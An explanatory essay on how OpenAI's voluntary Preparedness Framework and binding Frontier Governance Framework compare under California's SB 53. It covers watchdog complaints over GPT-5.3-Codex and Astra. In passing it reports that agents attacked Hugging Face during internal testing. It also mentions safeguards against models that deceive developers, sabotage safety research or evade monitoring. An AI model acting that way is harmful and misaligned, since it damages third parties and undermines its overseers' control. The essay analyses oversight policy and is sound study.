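| Stopping development | Halt development of a model with "Critical" capability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No duty to halt development, but no deployment while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels |
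| Outside testing | OpenAI will use outside testers if it thinks a model warrants it and suitable testing is available | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges capabilities and safeguards, then makes recommendations to the chief executive | Recommendations inform the decision "as available and appropriate" |
| Models used internally | Covers internal agents that substantially advance capability | Mostly covers models released externally, and internal ones "in some cases" |

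Not For Private Gain (2026) called the new document "a watered-down version" of the old one. That criticism is fair when it comes to stopping development, because in the binding text OpenAI explicitly bans only the deployment of a model with unacceptable risk. A researcher could argue that development of such a model must stop too, since OpenAI writes that a model "may be approved for continued development" if its remaining risk is acceptable.

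The critics' point about outside testing is weaker, because the voluntary promise already depended on OpenAI deciding it wanted the tests. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, also had little independence to lose. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints its members and can make decisions without it. The Preparedness Framework says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The binding document refers readers to the appendix containing these rules, but only for "additional detail", which seems a weak basis for a legal duty.

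The limit on internal models matters more. Suppose OpenAI has a model that can break into well-defended computer systems, and only its own engineers use it. Under the Preparedness Framework, a researcher could demand that OpenAI halt development until it had specified safeguards, but the binding framework might not cover the model. This gap is serious because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage during internal testing.

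The binding document is broader in other respects. It adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks OpenAI assesses. It also applies to harms that kill more than 50 people or cost $1 billion, while the Preparedness Framework concentrates on thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The lower thresholds match the definition in SB 53, so the law seems to have made OpenAI write down commitments about smaller disasters.

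### What a safety employee can cite as law

A researcher at OpenAI who objects to a release can now cite several legal duties. OpenAI must run evaluations before deploying a covered model, and it must not deploy the model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It must also document why it considers the risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail.

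But OpenAI decides which risks are acceptable. If the researcher thinks a risk is too high and the chief executive disagrees, the framework gives an outsider little basis for deciding who is right. The researcher has a much stronger case if the company skipped the evaluations or never wrote the justification. The biologist at the Army Corps of Engineers is in a similar position after *Seven County*, since courts are more willing to fault an agency for omitting a required step than for poor judgment.

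Some useful rights exist only in the voluntary document. For example, any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. Without that summary, a researcher might not know that a required evaluation was missing.

The Preparedness Framework may still have some indirect legal force. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless they act reasonably and in good faith. If OpenAI told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework while managers ignored it, a researcher could report the false statement. California could also argue that the document is itself a framework under the law, which defines the term broadly as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. No court appears to have decided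 whether a company with two such documents can choose which one binds it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In its safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability and wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards". This was a precaution, as OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

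The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had left out the safeguards against misalignment. These protect against a model that acts contrary to its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging safety research. The complaint relied on the Preparedness Framework because the Frontier Governance Framework did not exist yet.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, based on indirect tests and the judgment of experts including the Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied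 that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

In the Preparedness Framework's table of safeguards, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cybersecurity capability, and attaches no condition about independence. That condition appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the danger. The Midas Project's reading is closer to the text, but OpenAI's fits the apparent purpose of the safeguard. Whether OpenAI breached the framework would also depend on how widely it used the model internally, which outsiders cannot easily find out.

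The dispute shows a risk in letting companies write the rules. A company could gain from unclear wording, because a judge deciding whether to impose a penalty might give it the benefit of the doubt. An OpenAI researcher who read the table literally would have heard the same answer from a manager, and there would have been no neutral person to settle the disagreement before the release.

### The complaint about Astra

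The voluntary promise to halt development was tested that summer. On August 18, OpenAI said that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability, and that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused some of its training and testing, then restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI released the model within days.

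OpenAI had announced safeguards by then, including isolated testing environments and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising these measures, although it had promised to update the framework before any model became this capable. Still, an unenforceable rule appears to have contributed to a pause. It is hard to say how much, because the company had disclosed the Hugging Face attack only four weeks earlier and had other strong reasons to slow down.

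Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. According to the Midas Project, since May OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing an assessment of loss of control or the risk tiers described in its binding Frontier Governance Framework.

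OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It added that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted the regulations.

The complaint about missing tiers is probably the weaker part. OpenAI promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and did not set any for manipulation. Its description of the top cybersecurity tier is almost word for word the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical, so by calling Astra Critical, the company had told the public much the same thing as if it had named that tier.

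Loss of control is harder for OpenAI to explain, because the Preparedness Framework has no matching category. In the binding framework, OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under that framework. If OpenAI assessed Astra for this risk, it had to publish a summary, and if it made no assessment, it seems to have broken its own rule. OpenAI might answer that other tests in its safety reports cover this risk, since it regularly tests whether models deceive people or evade monitoring. A regulator could check that by comparing the documents.

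There is no public sign that California has penalised anyone under SB 53. In February Attorney General Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation of GPT-5.3-Codex, and his November lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on other laws.

### A $1 million penalty and the cost of delay

The smallest company that counts as a large developer takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. For Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum penalty equals about eight minutes of revenue.

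If postponing a model for a week cost Anthropic only 1 percent of that week's sales, the company would lose nearly $13 million. That is revenue rather than profit, and some customers would buy later, but others might switch to a rival permanently. Safeguards can also cost far more than the fine. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), which would add $20 million to a $100 million training run.

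The total could exceed $1 million because SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. If California treated four missing assessments for each of the three releases as separate violations, the maximum would be $12 million. Even that would be small compared with the value of releasing a leading model on time.

An executive who thinks only about the fine therefore has little reason to delay, but the other consequences may matter more. A state's finding that a company lied about its safety work could alarm customers and investors, and a lawsuit could expose internal messages. Many managers also dislike being told in writing that a plan is illegal, whatever the penalty. These effects depend on the attorney general being willing to bring a case, and managers have not yet seen one.

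### Whether companies promise less

A company gains little legal benefit from adding a voluntary safety practice to its binding framework, and it could then break the law by failing to follow that practice. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to keep the practice in a separate document. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, while the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework. The frequent use of "may" and "as appropriate" in the binding text suggests careful legal editing.

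The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that companies write "largely inadequate" standards for themselves and seem to set even these aside when they conflict with releasing a model. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that under SB 53 companies have to do little more than adopt a voluntary plan of their choice and be honest about following it.

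The law cannot be the only cause of weaker promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, that some commitments had apparently weakened without clear justification. About eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, but its chief science officer blamed competition. A $1 million fine seems too small to make a company remove a promise it valued, although the company's lawyers may worry more about the publicity.

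Defenders of a narrow law can reply that the broader promises were weak to begin with. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues put their main finding in the title of their 2025 paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. OpenAI's chief executive can accept a risk that the advisory group considers too high, and the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival, but nobody outside the company could enforce those conditions.

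A modest legal duty lets the researcher report a missing assessment to the attorney general, who can act on it, and OpenAI would take a legal risk by retaliating. The researcher can only complain internally if the company breaks a voluntary promise. On balance, the binding framework is more useful to staff who object to a missing assessment, and the voluntary one is more useful to staff who want development to stop, at least while OpenAI's leaders still feel bound by it.

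A stricter law might not have passed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones resembling industry practice had become law. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the approach of the California, New York and Illinois laws nationally, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Companies evidently find these duties tolerable, which could mean that the laws are sensible or that they demand too little.

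The next revision of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework will give some indication of whether companies promise less when their promises are legally binding. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. So far this is only a guideline. If OpenAI added it to the framework, a researcher could report a training run that continued without the documentation as a breach of California law.

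### The employees' request to the government

Even a strict framework binds only the company that wrote it, so a researcher who asks for a long delay will hear that competitors won't wait. Employees of leading AI companies asked for help with this problem on July 28 in the statement Pacing the Frontier (2026), which had 1,134 signatories at first and later 1,171. The signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

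In a statement, AI staff asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, including technical tools and forms of governance. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the statement did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. The signatories wanted governments to have the option later.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it. This support from management makes it weak evidence that staff can change their employers' minds, but fairly good evidence that many leaders of these companies do not think a charter or a safety framework is enough. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

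Executives can use the same point to avoid acting alone. But they have also publicly asked for outside limits, and researchers can remind them of this. On September 14, the day Fortune reported the allegations about Astra, Sam Altman called for federal regulation and government help coordinating an international slowdown treaty with China. Until governments agree on such a treaty, a safety employee in California who wants to delay a release can cite only the rules the employer has chosen to write.
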